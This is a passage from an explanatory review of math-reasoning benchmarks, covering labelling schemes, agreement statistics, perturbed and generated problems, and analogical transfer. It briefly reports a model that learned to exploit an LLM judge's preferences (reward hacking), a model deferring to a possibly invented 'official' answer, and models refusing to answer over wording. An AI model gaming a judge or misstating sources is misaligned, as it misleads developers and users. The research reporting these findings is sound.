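The numerator counts the units that have the label *h*, and the denominator counts all the heuristic labels in the trace. Song and colleagues illustrate the labelling with an invented trace about 120 chickens and rabbits with 328 legs. The first unit introduces letters for the two unknowns. In the second, the solver considers trying out numbers but rejects this as too slow, so the unit has two labels, one for exploring examples and one for checking. The third eliminates one unknown to get 44 rabbits and 76 chickens, and its label is in the family of analogies and related theorems. The last unit only states the answer. The trace has four heuristic labels, each from a different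 family, so each of those families has a share of 1/4.

The formula gives every label equal weight, however much the step matters. In the proof that √2 is irrational, the assumption that it is a fraction might be one unit in ten. Contradiction would then have a share of about a tenth, although the whole proof depends on it. The shares can also fail to show brute force. In another example, a model had to find the probability that three different numbers chosen from 1 to 6 can be the sides of a triangle. It checked all 20 triples one by one, wrongly accepted 2, 3 and 5, and answered 8/20 instead of 7/20. The checking is labelled as routine calculation, so it would not appear in u(h).

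The shares are better suited to comparing models' habits over many traces. Song and colleagues use them to compare traces on original and changed problems, and to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In all four pairs of models, the successful solutions after this training had profiles much like the earlier ones. The range of profiles narrowed most for Olmo-3-7B, whose solutions after training came close to only 71% of the earlier profiles, compared with 87% to 95% for the others.

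### Checking the labels

These comparisons depend on labels assigned by a language model. To test such labels, Song and colleagues built a *gold standard*, a set of 48 traces labelled by four people. The traces contain 1,598 content units, and the four discussed each disagreement until they agreed on an interpretation. The traces come from four models working on six problems and one hard perturbation of each, so heuristics that these problems do not require may rarely appear. Song and colleagues do not report how often the four people agreed before the discussion, so it is hard to know how well any annotator could do.

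Six language models then labelled the same units. The best, Grok-4.1-Fast, had an F1 score of 77.16% and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.909. The AC1 is much higher mainly because it counts labels that both sides left out as agreement.

F1 counts only labels that the model assigned or should have assigned. It combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the model found. The formula is 2*m*/(2*m* + *e* + *o*), where *m* is the number of matching labels, *e* the number of extra labels from the model, and *o* the number it omitted. If a model gave the greatest-common-divisor passage two of its three labels and no others, its F1 for that unit would be 4/(4 + 0 + 1) = 80%. Song and colleagues average this over all units. An F1 of 77% means, very roughly, that one label in four is wrong or missing.

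AC1 treats each family as a yes-or-no question about every unit and corrects the rate of agreement for chance. As Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, set out, the formula for two annotators is

AC1 = (pₐ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), with pₑ = 2π(1 − π),

where pₐ is the proportion of units on which the annotators agree and π is the average proportion to which they assign the label. The statistician Kilem Gwet, who devised the measure, assumed that chance agreement happens only when somebody is guessing, and that guessing is most common when yes and no are about equally frequent. The chance term pₑ is therefore 0.5 for a label on half the units, and close to 0 for a rare one.

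Suppose a person and a model label 1,000 units. The table gives three possible results for a single label, with F1 calculated for that label over all the units. It also gives Cohen's kappa, an older and more common measure that uses the same formula as AC1 but with a different chance term.

| Result for one label | Both assign it | Only one does | Neither does | F1 | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
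| Common label, on 500 units each | 300 | 400 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rare label, on 50 units each | 30 | 40 | 930 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rare label that the model never assigns | 0 | 50 | 950 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first two rows the model is equally good at finding the label, but AC1 rises from 0.20 to 0.96 because annotators usually agree that a rare label is absent. In the last row the model misses every case and still gets an AC1 of 0.95. Many of the eleven families are rare, as Song and colleagues point out, so the model could recognize some of them poorly and still average an AC1 of 0.909, which makes F1 more informative here.

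AC1 is still worth using because kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* puts the threshold for this problem at about 60% of cases. In a psychiatric example from *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, pairs of raters agreed on at least 88% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, yet one pair had a kappa of only 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. However, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappa values with AC1 values, and against applying to AC1 the usual verbal scale for kappa, on which anything above 0.8 is "almost perfect".

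Song and colleagues also compared two annotator models, Grok-4.1-Fast and Qwen3.5-27B, on 1,370 traces. The two models produced very similar shares u(h), with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would mean identical proportions). Errors in individual labels may partly cancel out over a whole trace. But the two models could make the same errors, and most of these traces have no human labels.

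### Labels for a single problem, and problems made for a label

Yang and colleagues group the known solutions to each problem by their main idea. They make new groups for each problem instead of using a general list, because casework in one problem may have little in common with casework in another. Two people independently coded 30 problems. After Yang and colleagues matched up groups that the coders had named differently, the coders agreed in 93.3% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.865. Dividing up the solutions to one problem is probably easier than placing them on a general list, and kappa is a different measure from AC1, so these figures do not show whether the labels are more or less reliable than SHAPE's.

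Even judgments about a single problem are hard to automate safely. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a language model, calibrated against human judgments, that assesses how much correct solutions to the same problem differ in approach. When the researchers rewarded another model for scoring well with this judge, that model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of broadening its approaches. Labels accurate enough to describe solutions may therefore be too inaccurate for training.

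A designer can also write a program that generates problems for one strategy, as in the benchmark OMEGA, instead of labelling finished problems. A generator for the cubes problem, for instance, would vary the number of cubes of each colour and always leave one cube out. The bijection would work for every problem it produced, but casework would too, so the label guarantees only that the strategy is available.

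### One problem, two proofs

The type assigned to a problem can depend heavily on the classification scheme. One example is this problem from the 1977 International Mathematical Olympiad: In a finite sequence of real numbers, any seven consecutive terms have a negative sum and any eleven consecutive terms have a positive sum. What is the greatest possible number of terms?

The answer is 16. One sequence that works has −13 in positions 3, 7, 10 and 14 and 5 everywhere else. Any seven consecutive terms then add up to −1 and any eleven to 1. It remains to show that 17 terms are impossible.

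One proof uses a table. Suppose there are 17 terms. Write terms 1 to 11 in the first row, terms 2 to 12 in the second, and so on down to terms 7 to 17 in the seventh. Each row has eleven consecutive terms, so its sum is positive, and so is the sum of the whole table. But each column has seven consecutive terms, so its sum is negative, and the sum of the whole table must also be negative, which is a contradiction.

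The other proof uses running totals. Let sₙ be the sum of the first *n* terms, with s₀ = 0. The conditions become sₙ₊₇ < sₙ and sₙ₊₁₁ > sₙ. With 17 terms, they link up into a single chain:

0 < s₁₁ < s₄ < s₁₅ < s₈ < s₁ < s₁₂ < s₅ < s₁₆ < s₉ < s₂ < s₁₃ < s₆ < s₁₇ < s₁₀ < s₃ < s₁₄ < s₇ < 0.

No number can be both greater and less than 0, so this is again a contradiction. The proof also gives examples with 16 terms. Without s₁₇, the chain breaks in two, and any totals that follow the remaining order give a valid sequence.

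Zhang and colleagues use this problem in two tasks. Finding at least two solutions tests the ability to invent new methods, and saying which of two given solutions is more elegant tests aesthetic judgment. The table below adds the labels that the other two schemes would probably give, though another coder might choose differently.

| Scheme | Proof by table | Proof by running totals |
|---|---|---|
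| Zhang and colleagues | Inventing methods or aesthetic judgment, depending on the task | The same |
| *CombiGraph-Vis* | Double counting as the primary label, with contradiction | Contradiction as the primary label, perhaps with telescoping sums or "OTHER" |
| Song and colleagues | Notation or auxiliary objects, and contradiction | The same two families |

The skill label depends only on the task, so both proofs get the same one. The technique labels differ between the two proofs. SHAPE would probably put both proofs in the same family, notation and auxiliary objects, because that family covers both drawing up a table and defining running totals, although its finer sub-labels might distinguish them. Yang and colleagues would list two strategies for this problem, and would add a third if someone found one.

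### What each scheme can compare

The schemes label different things, so their results support different comparisons.

| Scheme | What gets the label | What it can compare | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills fixed in advance (Zhang and colleagues) | The task | Models, by their scores on each skill | A model may use another strategy |
| Techniques in a reference solution (*CombiGraph-Vis*) | The reference solution | Problems, and models by their scores on each technique | The model's own solution has no label |
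| Core techniques (Wang and colleagues) | The main moves in a proof | Proofs, by the number and kind of techniques | Different strategies share a class |
| Heuristics in a trace (Song and colleagues) | Each step a model writes | Traces, and so models or versions of a problem | The overall structure of the argument gets lost |
| Strategies for one problem (Yang and colleagues) | Each solution | Solutions to one problem, and models by how many strategies they find | Labels do not carry over to other problems |
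| Problem generators | Every problem from one program | Models, and problems of different sizes | Other strategies may work too |

Scoring a model on "contradiction problems" requires labels on the problems, while claiming that it argued by contradiction requires a label on its own solution. Checking whether a model used the intended strategy requires both, in the same vocabulary. Combining one scheme's strategy tags with another's step labels would not be enough, since the tag "extremal principle" has no matching family in SHAPE.

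## How do designers stop a model from reusing a stored answer or method?

Even an accurate label on a solution does not show whether the model worked out the strategy or remembered it. Designers therefore try to use problems that a model cannot solve from memory, though it is easier to prevent the reuse of stored answers than of stored methods.

### New problems and little-used sources

The simplest defence is to use problems that did not exist when the model was trained. MathArena tests models on recent contests, but this protection weakens as solutions spread online and later models learn from them. Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner (2025) point out in *EEFSUVA* that GPT-5, for example, came out after the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so its score on that contest may reflect some exposure. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) adds that contests supply only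 a limited number of problems. Unsolved research problems, which make up most levels of the benchmark in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), have no published solution to memorise. But a new problem may still need only a standard trick, so novelty protects against stored answers much better than against stored methods.

Khatibi and colleagues looked instead for old problems that few people had copied. Their 39 problems come mostly from regional and national olympiads in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, with a few from the works of the mathematician Vladimir Arnold. All have numerical answers. The researchers gave each problem to two models in two separate chats and counted it as failed only if both answers were wrong. GPT-5 Thinking solved 14 of the 39, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none.

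The olympiad problems are between five and forty years old, so the models may well have seen some of them. Khatibi and colleagues argue that exposure would have raised the scores, so the low scores reflect real difficulty. This is reasonable for the problems the models failed, but it does not show how GPT-5 solved the other 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of zero is also odd, because it scored 71.9% on *MathNet* (2026), a collection of olympiad problems from around the world. Obscurity alone therefore probably does not explain the zero, and the choice of these 39 problems presumably mattered a great deal.

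One of the failures seems to involve a stored answer. The problem describes a game with *n* boxes of coins and asks for the smallest *n*, in terms of a number *k*, that lets the game go on forever. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried small cases, and the results did not match a formula that it called "the value from the official IMO Shortlist" in its trace. It took this as a sign that its own analysis might be wrong, then answered with a very similar formula that had an exception for *k* = 1. Khatibi and colleagues, who had not mentioned any contest, think the model recognised a similar problem and imported that problem's answer. The model may instead have made up the shortlist answer, but either way it gave a supposed official answer more weight than its own work.

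### Changing numbers and symbols

Designers can also reuse a known problem by changing its details. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. Small complications in the text cut some models' success rates by up to 65%, and the paper concluded that the language models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning.

That conclusion is now largely out of date. Another study from 2024 changed the numbers in contest problems and found that accuracy fell by 58% to 80% in relative terms, but the best model it tested was GPT-4. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found no such gaps in newer models, which they took as a sign of progress. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorts the text of problems from the AIME, an American contest, in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4 lost only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%.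 Some smaller open models lost about half their accuracy, as did Claude 4.6 Opus, an exception among the leading models. These losses may have little to do with mathematics, because some of the distortions are visual encodings that a model has to decode before it can start on the problem.

Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, made changes of this kind to university-level mathematics. They started from 100 problems with almost no text, such as integrals and limits, and produced 35,368 problems in all. A typical change turns

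∫ x²eˣ dx into ∫ x²e^(Fx) dx,

where *F* is an unspecified constant. A solver can substitute *t* = *Fx* and then integrate by parts as before. Replacing x² with x^(2B) would not qualify, because the answer then involves the gamma function and requires further knowledge. In the terms used here, the first change is a simple perturbation and the second a hard one.

Three models, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, each scored about 78% on the full set, 20 points ahead of the next best. Shalyt and colleagues see this as a possible leap in robustness, with leading models doing better on the variants than their scores on the original problems would predict. However, most of the advantage comes from variants that insert complicated expressions equal to 1, such as sin²x + cos²x. On these, o4-mini fell from 95% to 79%, while the older GPT-4.1 fell from 79% to 39%. On variants that only added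 symbols, o4-mini lost 23 points and GPT-4.1 lost 14. The best models of 2025 were therefore very good at simplifying the inserted expressions, but they still made many more mistakes on symbolic variants than on the originals.

Shalyt and colleagues also tested how much a stored answer would help by putting the original problem and its answer into the prompt for three models. The models improved by 2%, 27% and 43.5% on variants that replace every added symbol with 1, which leaves the problem mathematically unchanged. The average gains were only 2%, 5.1% and 6.8% on variants with three-digit numbers or three added symbols, so the stored answer helped little once the correct answer changed. Shalyt and colleagues accept that developers could train models on the same kinds of changes, and would welcome it because they regard improvement on freshly generated variants as a sign of deeper understanding.

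### Generating problems by program

Designers can use a program to create new problems for every test, so that there is no fixed list for a model to memorise. Srivastava and colleagues wrote generators for 44 tasks, ranging from adding up lists of numbers to Sudoku, and their software also checks the answers. They estimate that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. Even if a training set contained 10¹² of a task's problems, the chance that it included a newly generated one would be below one in a thousand.

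That number overstates the variety. One of the tasks is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The generator varies the number of discs, the starting position and the labels on the pegs. Labelling the pegs with three different letters gives 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 versions of every puzzle, and anyone who can solve one version can solve them all.

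Srivastava and colleagues claim only to prevent models from memorising exact problems. They count a general solution learned from similar problems as genuine learning, which is what they want to measure. That is a fair position, but it means that many of the tasks test whether a model can carry out a known procedure without error. In the Tower of Hanoi, moving a full tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 63 for six. Most of the open models did well with three to five discs and failed completely with six or more, very probably because they chose the right strategy but made mistakes in tracking the positions of the discs.

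### Changing a condition

None of these defences stops a model from reusing a method, so some designers alter problems so that the usual method gives a wrong answer. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles in Chinese for *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and changed as few words as possible to make each need a completely different solution. The benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs based on images.

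In one pair of problems, two cars leave cities 300 km apart at the same time, at 60 and 70 km/h. In the original, they drive towards each other, and the solver has to work out when they meet, which is after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 86% on the original text problems, but 30% and 23% respectively on the altered ones. The models may have treated the changes as typing errors and answered the original questions. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and should be read literally. The score on altered problems rose to 41% for o1 but only to 26% for DeepSeek-R1. Across all the models, the average drop from the original scores shrank from 52 points to 47.

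The models' tendency to mistake changes for typing errors therefore explains only part of the gap. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for instance by refusing to say whether a game was fair because the puzzle didn't define fairness.

Method reuse does not explain all of the remaining gap either. Thirty-two of the text problems have no solution, and a model may do badly on those because nearly every problem it trained on had one. Yan and colleagues also selected originals that leading models could already solve, so scores on the originals are unusually high.

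### Changes that invalidate the method

Huang and colleagues applied the idea to harder problems and added a control. They started from 279 problems at the hardest level (level 5) of MATH, a well-known set of American high-school contest problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each problem, a simple perturbation and a hard one. Each variant had to stay close to the original wording but have a different answer, so a model could not succeed by recalling the old one. An independent annotator checked each variant. Huang and colleagues did not let the models run code, because a brute-force program can solve many of the problems.

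In one of the originals, ten people sit around a table and someone picks three of them at random to give a presentation. What is the probability that the three are sitting in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to pick three people out of ten. The middle person determines the other two, so 10 of these ways work, and the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

A simple perturbation might change the number of people at the table to eleven. There are then 165 ways to pick three people, and 11 of them work, so the same method gives 11/165 = 1/15.

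Huang and colleagues' hard variant again has ten people, but the three chosen people present in a specific order. The first and second presenters must have been neighbours, and so must the second and third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be anyone, the first can be either of that person's neighbours, and the third must be the other neighbour. That makes 10 × 2 = 20 ways, so the probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

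Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred that the three presenters had to be sitting together, but it treated this as the only condition and answered 1/12. It was right in 10 of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of its mistakes to this shortcut.

The example also shows that a method can fail only partly. A solver who stops at the old result, 1/12, gets the wrong answer, but can correct it with one more step. If three people are sitting together, the one in the middle presents second with probability 1/3, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

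All 18 models did worse on the hard variants than on the simple ones. The table gives the accuracy of four of them, in per cent. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which the models first received the original problem with its solution.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Simple, with original shown | Hard, with original shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
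| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 94.6 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 77.1 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 83.2 | 49.5 |

o1-mini scored 16.49 points lower on the hard variants than on the simple ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. Stored answers explain little of this drop, since only 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers on the hard variants matched the answer to the original problem. For most models, the share was below 10%.

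The simple variants are better for detecting stored answers. MetaMath-13B, an older model, solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from its test set. It scored 7% on simple variants of the training problems, so most of its success on the originals depended on having been trained on those exact problems.

To estimate how often models reused a method, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors by each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to reuse. On 56 problems, o1-mini failed the hard variant after solving the original or the simple one. If the sample is typical, reuse explains about 22 of these failures, or 8 percentage points, roughly half of the drop in its accuracy. But 20 errors is a small sample, and many of them also involved other mistakes, such as missed cases or faulty algebra.

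Showing a model the original problem as an example should make it more likely to reuse the original method. This helped nearly every model on the simple variants, where that method still works, but most models gained less than 5 points on the hard variants. The overall score for o1-mini did not change, because 24 hard problems went from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. Huang and colleagues think the example supplied useful knowledge in some cases and misled the model in others.

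Some of these reversals would probably happen without any example. On one hard problem, o1-mini succeeded in 75% of 20 attempts, and at that rate two attempts will have different outcomes more than a third of the time. The original was also more helpful than an unrelated problem from the same category, with which o1-mini scored 76.0% on the hard variants. So the experiment shows that the original helps much less when its method no longer fits, but it gives only weak evidence that the original misleads the model.

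Most newer results are for smaller models. Song and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base, released in 2026, on the 115 problems from MATH's test set. Over 16 attempts per problem, it averaged 77.0% on the originals, 75.5% on the simple variants and 57.5% on the hard ones, a pattern similar to that of 2025. The leading models of 2026 did well on the distorted AIME problems, but the original solution method still works on those, so the results do not show how the models would do on hard perturbations.

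Some apparent gaps come from the software that marks the answers. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the instruction-tuned version on another set of MATH problems with one checker, but only 0.8 points higher with a second. Comparing simple and hard variants is safer because the model and checker stay the same, unless the answers to the hard variants are more awkward to write down.

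### Does a lower score mean that the model reused a method?

Hard perturbations require a different method, but Huang and colleagues also wanted them to require deeper understanding and more advanced skills. A model might therefore fail because it kept using the old method, or because it chose a suitable new one but could not carry it out.

To investigate this, Song and colleagues examined six models' reasoning traces on the same 115 triplets of original, simple and hard problems, and labelled the solutions with SHAPE's families of heuristics. If a model was reusing its old method on a hard variant, one might expect its mix of heuristics to stay close to the one it used on the original.

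They measured the distance between two mixes with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Suppose there are only two families of heuristics, with shares P = (0.6, 0.4) on one problem and Q = (0.4, 0.6) on another. The average of the two mixes is M = (0.5, 0.5). The divergence is the average distance of *P* and *Q* from *M*:

D = ½ Σ P(h) log₂(P(h)/M(h)) + ½ Σ Q(h) log₂(Q(h)/M(h)).

The first sum is 0.6 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.8, which is about 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029. The second sum is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is about 0.029 bits. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no family in common.

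The table shows accuracy in per cent and the average divergence of each variant from the original.

| Model | Accuracy, simple | Accuracy, hard | Divergence, simple | Divergence, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0 | 84.0 | .043 | .066 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0 | 76.0 | .047 | .070 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.0 | 71.0 | .049 | .072 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think-RLVR | 94.0 | 76.0 | .041 | .065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3 | 31.3 | .152 | .253 |
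| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.6 | 40.9 | .197 | .231 |

Every model was less accurate on the hard variants, even though its mix of heuristics changed more from the original than it did on the simple variants. The difference was statistically significant for all six models. Song and colleagues repeated the labelling for four of the models with a second annotator model and got the same result.

The shifts are modest, however. With only two families, a divergence of .043 corresponds to a split of about 62/38 becoming 38/62, and .066 to a split of about 65/35 becoming 35/65. Some divergence is normal even when the method stays the same, as the simple variants show.

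Song and colleagues correctly conclude that lower accuracy alone does not establish that a model's use of heuristics stayed the same. This weakens any argument that infers method reuse from a drop in score alone. They do not claim that the models never reuse a method inappropriately.

It is less clear whether the shift shows that models adapted. On a difficult problem, a model is likely to check its work more, try more examples and abandon more attempts. SHAPE labels all of these, so the mix of labels could change even if the model kept using its old method.

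Song and colleagues also compared only the first five content units of each trace, before most of this extra work begins. For Qwen3-8B, the hard variants still diverged more, at .190 against .160. Both figures are higher than for whole traces, probably because one different label matters more when there are only five. This early difference makes it unlikely that later difficulties explain the whole shift. But the opening of a solution tends to follow the wording of the problem, and a changed condition gives the model something new to restate or name.

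On the round-table problem, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated the new conditions and then wrongly gave the old answer of 1/12. The restatement would probably count as rephrasing the problem under SHAPE, so the model's mix of heuristics might well have changed even though it reused the old method.

The averages also combine solved and failed problems. Qwen3-8B solved 84% of the hard variants, so its average shift mostly describes successful solutions. It could have adapted on those and reused the old method on many of the problems it failed. The models that shifted most also did not do best. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest divergence on the hard variants and lost 27 points, though its short traces may inflate the divergence.

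A better test would calculate the divergence separately for solved and failed variants, and would include harder variants on which the old method still works. If the mix of heuristics shifted as much on these harder variants, difficulty alone could explain the result.

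## Do models carry a method from one problem to an analogous one?

An analogous problem needs the same method as the original but differs in almost everything else, whereas a hard perturbation keeps the wording and changes the method. Psychologists studied how people transfer methods between analogous problems long before anyone could test this in language models, and found that people often fail to notice an analogy they are able to use.

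### The fortress and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour at once from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

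Some of the students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general splits his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. In one experiment, 76% of students who were told to use this story found at least part of the ray solution, compared with 8% of students without a story.

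The two problems have no objects in common. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, and the small groups to the weak rays, only because they play the same roles. In both problems, a strong force on one path does damage, while weak forces on many paths combine at the target. Like Pólya, the psychologist Dedre Gentner defined analogy by shared relations. In her structure-mapping theory (1983), the objects need not be alike.

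Even here, the match is imperfect. The army corresponds to the rays, but the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy the healthy tissue. Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish mapping one problem onto another from adapting its solution to handle differences like this one.

An analogy can also carry over a bad idea. In another experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and many suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another. Of those who did, 42% went on to suggest spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 14% of the others. This would not work because the healthy tissue would still receive as much radiation as the tumour. The suggestion looks much like method reuse, though the students may not have believed in it, since they had to write down every proposal they thought of.

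### Noticing an analogy and using one

In a further experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, including the one about the fortress, for what they thought was a memory test, and then worked on the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Only 3 of the other 15 did, and two of those 3 gave partial solutions and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so the students without a hint mostly failed to notice that it was relevant.

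The hint mattered less when people read only the fortress story: 43% found the solution without a hint, and the total rose to 76% after one. Pedone (2001) summarises this work and a follow-up by the same researchers, reporting that about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% with a story, and another 50% or so once they get a hint. *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, a replication by Bauernschmidt, found that students who read the story but got no hint did no better than students who had not read it. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) describes the same pattern in other research, where people usually apply a known case well but often fail to recall it in a new context.

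The equivalent of the hint for a language model is a prompt that contains a solved analogue and an instruction to use it. The model then only has to map the solution onto the new problem and adapt it. If the prompt contains only the new problem, the model has to retrieve a suitable method from its training. A failure may then mean that it never learned the method, did not retrieve it or could not adapt it. Gick and Holyoak could separate these explanations because they knew what the students had read and could add the hint later.

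Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how well people and models use an analogy they are given. In one puzzle, *abcd* becomes *abce*, and the same change turns *ijkl* into *ijkm*. They then reordered the alphabet or replaced it with symbols, and included the new order in the prompt. People still did well on the simple puzzles, but three GPT models, the newest being GPT-4, did much worse. On complex puzzles, both people and models did poorly with or without the changes. These models are now old, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained for reasoning.

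### Pairs that match in structure

Testing analogy with mathematical problems requires pairs that share a solution method but differ in surface details. *CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to write them. One of the nine parts of its test covers analogical reasoning, using a new problem that should keep the original's approach, difficulty and required knowledge. In the paper's example, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. The analogue is about comic books but uses the same numbers, so both answers are 71. A model that remembered the original answer could therefore get the analogue right without using the method.

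The table shows accuracy in per cent on MATH, the set of school contest problems that Huang and colleagues perturbed. For the last column, the models first received an example built from a randomly chosen training problem.

| Model | Original problems | Analogues | Analogues, after a random example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.8 | 69.5 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.5 | 60.3 | 54.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.2 | 50.9 | 49.4 |

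The models did about as well on the analogues as on the originals, except for GPT-4, which scored 6 points lower. Marking may account for part of that drop, because GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers, and human checkers rejected up to 5% of a sample. The models received each analogue on its own, so the scores don't show whether they carried a method from one problem to the other.

The random examples lowered all three scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that an example with a different line of reasoning may disrupt the model's own. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show how an analogous example would affect the scores.

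Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, set stricter conditions. They call two science problems *isomorphic* if:

- they come from different sciences, out of physics, chemistry, biology and earth science;
- they have the same type of structure, such as recalling a formula and substituting values, or applying a conservation law;
- each fact needed for one corresponds to a fact needed for the other, and swapping the facts turns one solution into the other;
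- the two sets of facts do not overlap.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote partners for problems that came mostly from existing science tests, and three models judged whether the pairs met the conditions. The final benchmark has 144 pairs, with solutions of three to five steps.

Even with these checks, it is difficult to match the problems in a pair. In one pair, a liquid flows at 18 m/s where a pipe is 2 cm wide, and the solver must find its speed where the width is 3 cm. The speed is inversely proportional to the cross-sectional area, so it is 18 × (2/3)² = 8 m/s. In the partner problem, a gas diffuses through a membrane at 0.12 units per cm² where the area is 4 cm². Where the area is 6 cm², the rate is 0.12 × 4/6 = 0.08 units per cm². Only the pipe problem requires the solver to convert widths to areas. Skipping this step gives 12 m/s, which is one of the wrong options, so a model that knows the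 physics could still fail the pipe problem while solving the other.

Another sample pair has a wrong answer. Both problems ask for the probability that an average of several measurements falls within a certain range. The benchmark gives 0.6247 for both, but the correct answer to the second is about 0.878. The pair also breaks the fourth condition, because both problems need the same theorem from statistics.

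Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to test what extended reasoning adds. They made five comparisons, each between a reasoning model or setting and a standard one, and counted a gain when only the reasoning version solved a problem. They argue that if reasoning improved the procedure the two problems share, it should produce gains on both. In 63 of the 69 cases where a pair showed any gain, only one problem improved. They conclude that 91.3% of the gains depend on knowledge.

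That conclusion does not follow, because chance could produce much the same result. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 problems and lost 20, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. Such balanced changes look like random variation. If the gains in all five comparisons were random, about 97% of the affected pairs would have a gain on only one problem. There were six pairs with gains on both problems, compared with about two expected by chance, so there may even be a small shared benefit. A more direct test is whether solving one problem makes a model more likely to solve its partner than to solve an unrelated problem of equal difficulty.

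### Supplying examples that need the same skill

Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to supply models with relevant solved problems in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*. They asked GPT-4 to name the skill needed for each of 7,500 training problems from MATH. It produced about 5,000 names and merged them into 117 broader skills. For each test problem, the model chose a skill from this list and received worked examples with that label.

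GPT-4 solved 53.9% of the test problems with these examples and 50.3% with examples on the same topic, such as algebra or geometry. The skill labels also raised the score of a weaker model, Mixtral 8x7B, from 26.1% to 28.4%.

In this method, the model has to recognise what kind of problem it faces, but software then finds the examples. The labels, which include "trigonometry" and "understanding of triangles", are also narrower topics rather than strategies in the sense used here, so the gain may come from more closely matched subject matter.

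### Training on the same approach or the same topic

Novices and experts rely on different kinds of similarity when they sort problems. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) separates similarity in approach from similarity in topic to test which matters when a model learns from worked solutions.

They combined two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two approaches, invariants and double counting (counting the same things in two ways). This gives four groups of 500 problems. One group is the target, and a model trains on a group that shares either its approach or its topic. For example, if the target is combinatorics problems solved with invariants, the design is:

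| | Probability | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Same-approach training | Target |
| Double counting | Not used for this target | Same-topic training |

Three simple problems illustrate these groups, though they are not from the dataset:

- **Target.** Someone writes the numbers 1 to 10 on a board and keeps replacing two of them, *a* and *b*, with *a* + *b* − 1. What is the last number left? Each move lowers both the total and the count of numbers by 1, so their difference stays at 55 − 10 = 45. At the end there is one number, which must be 46.
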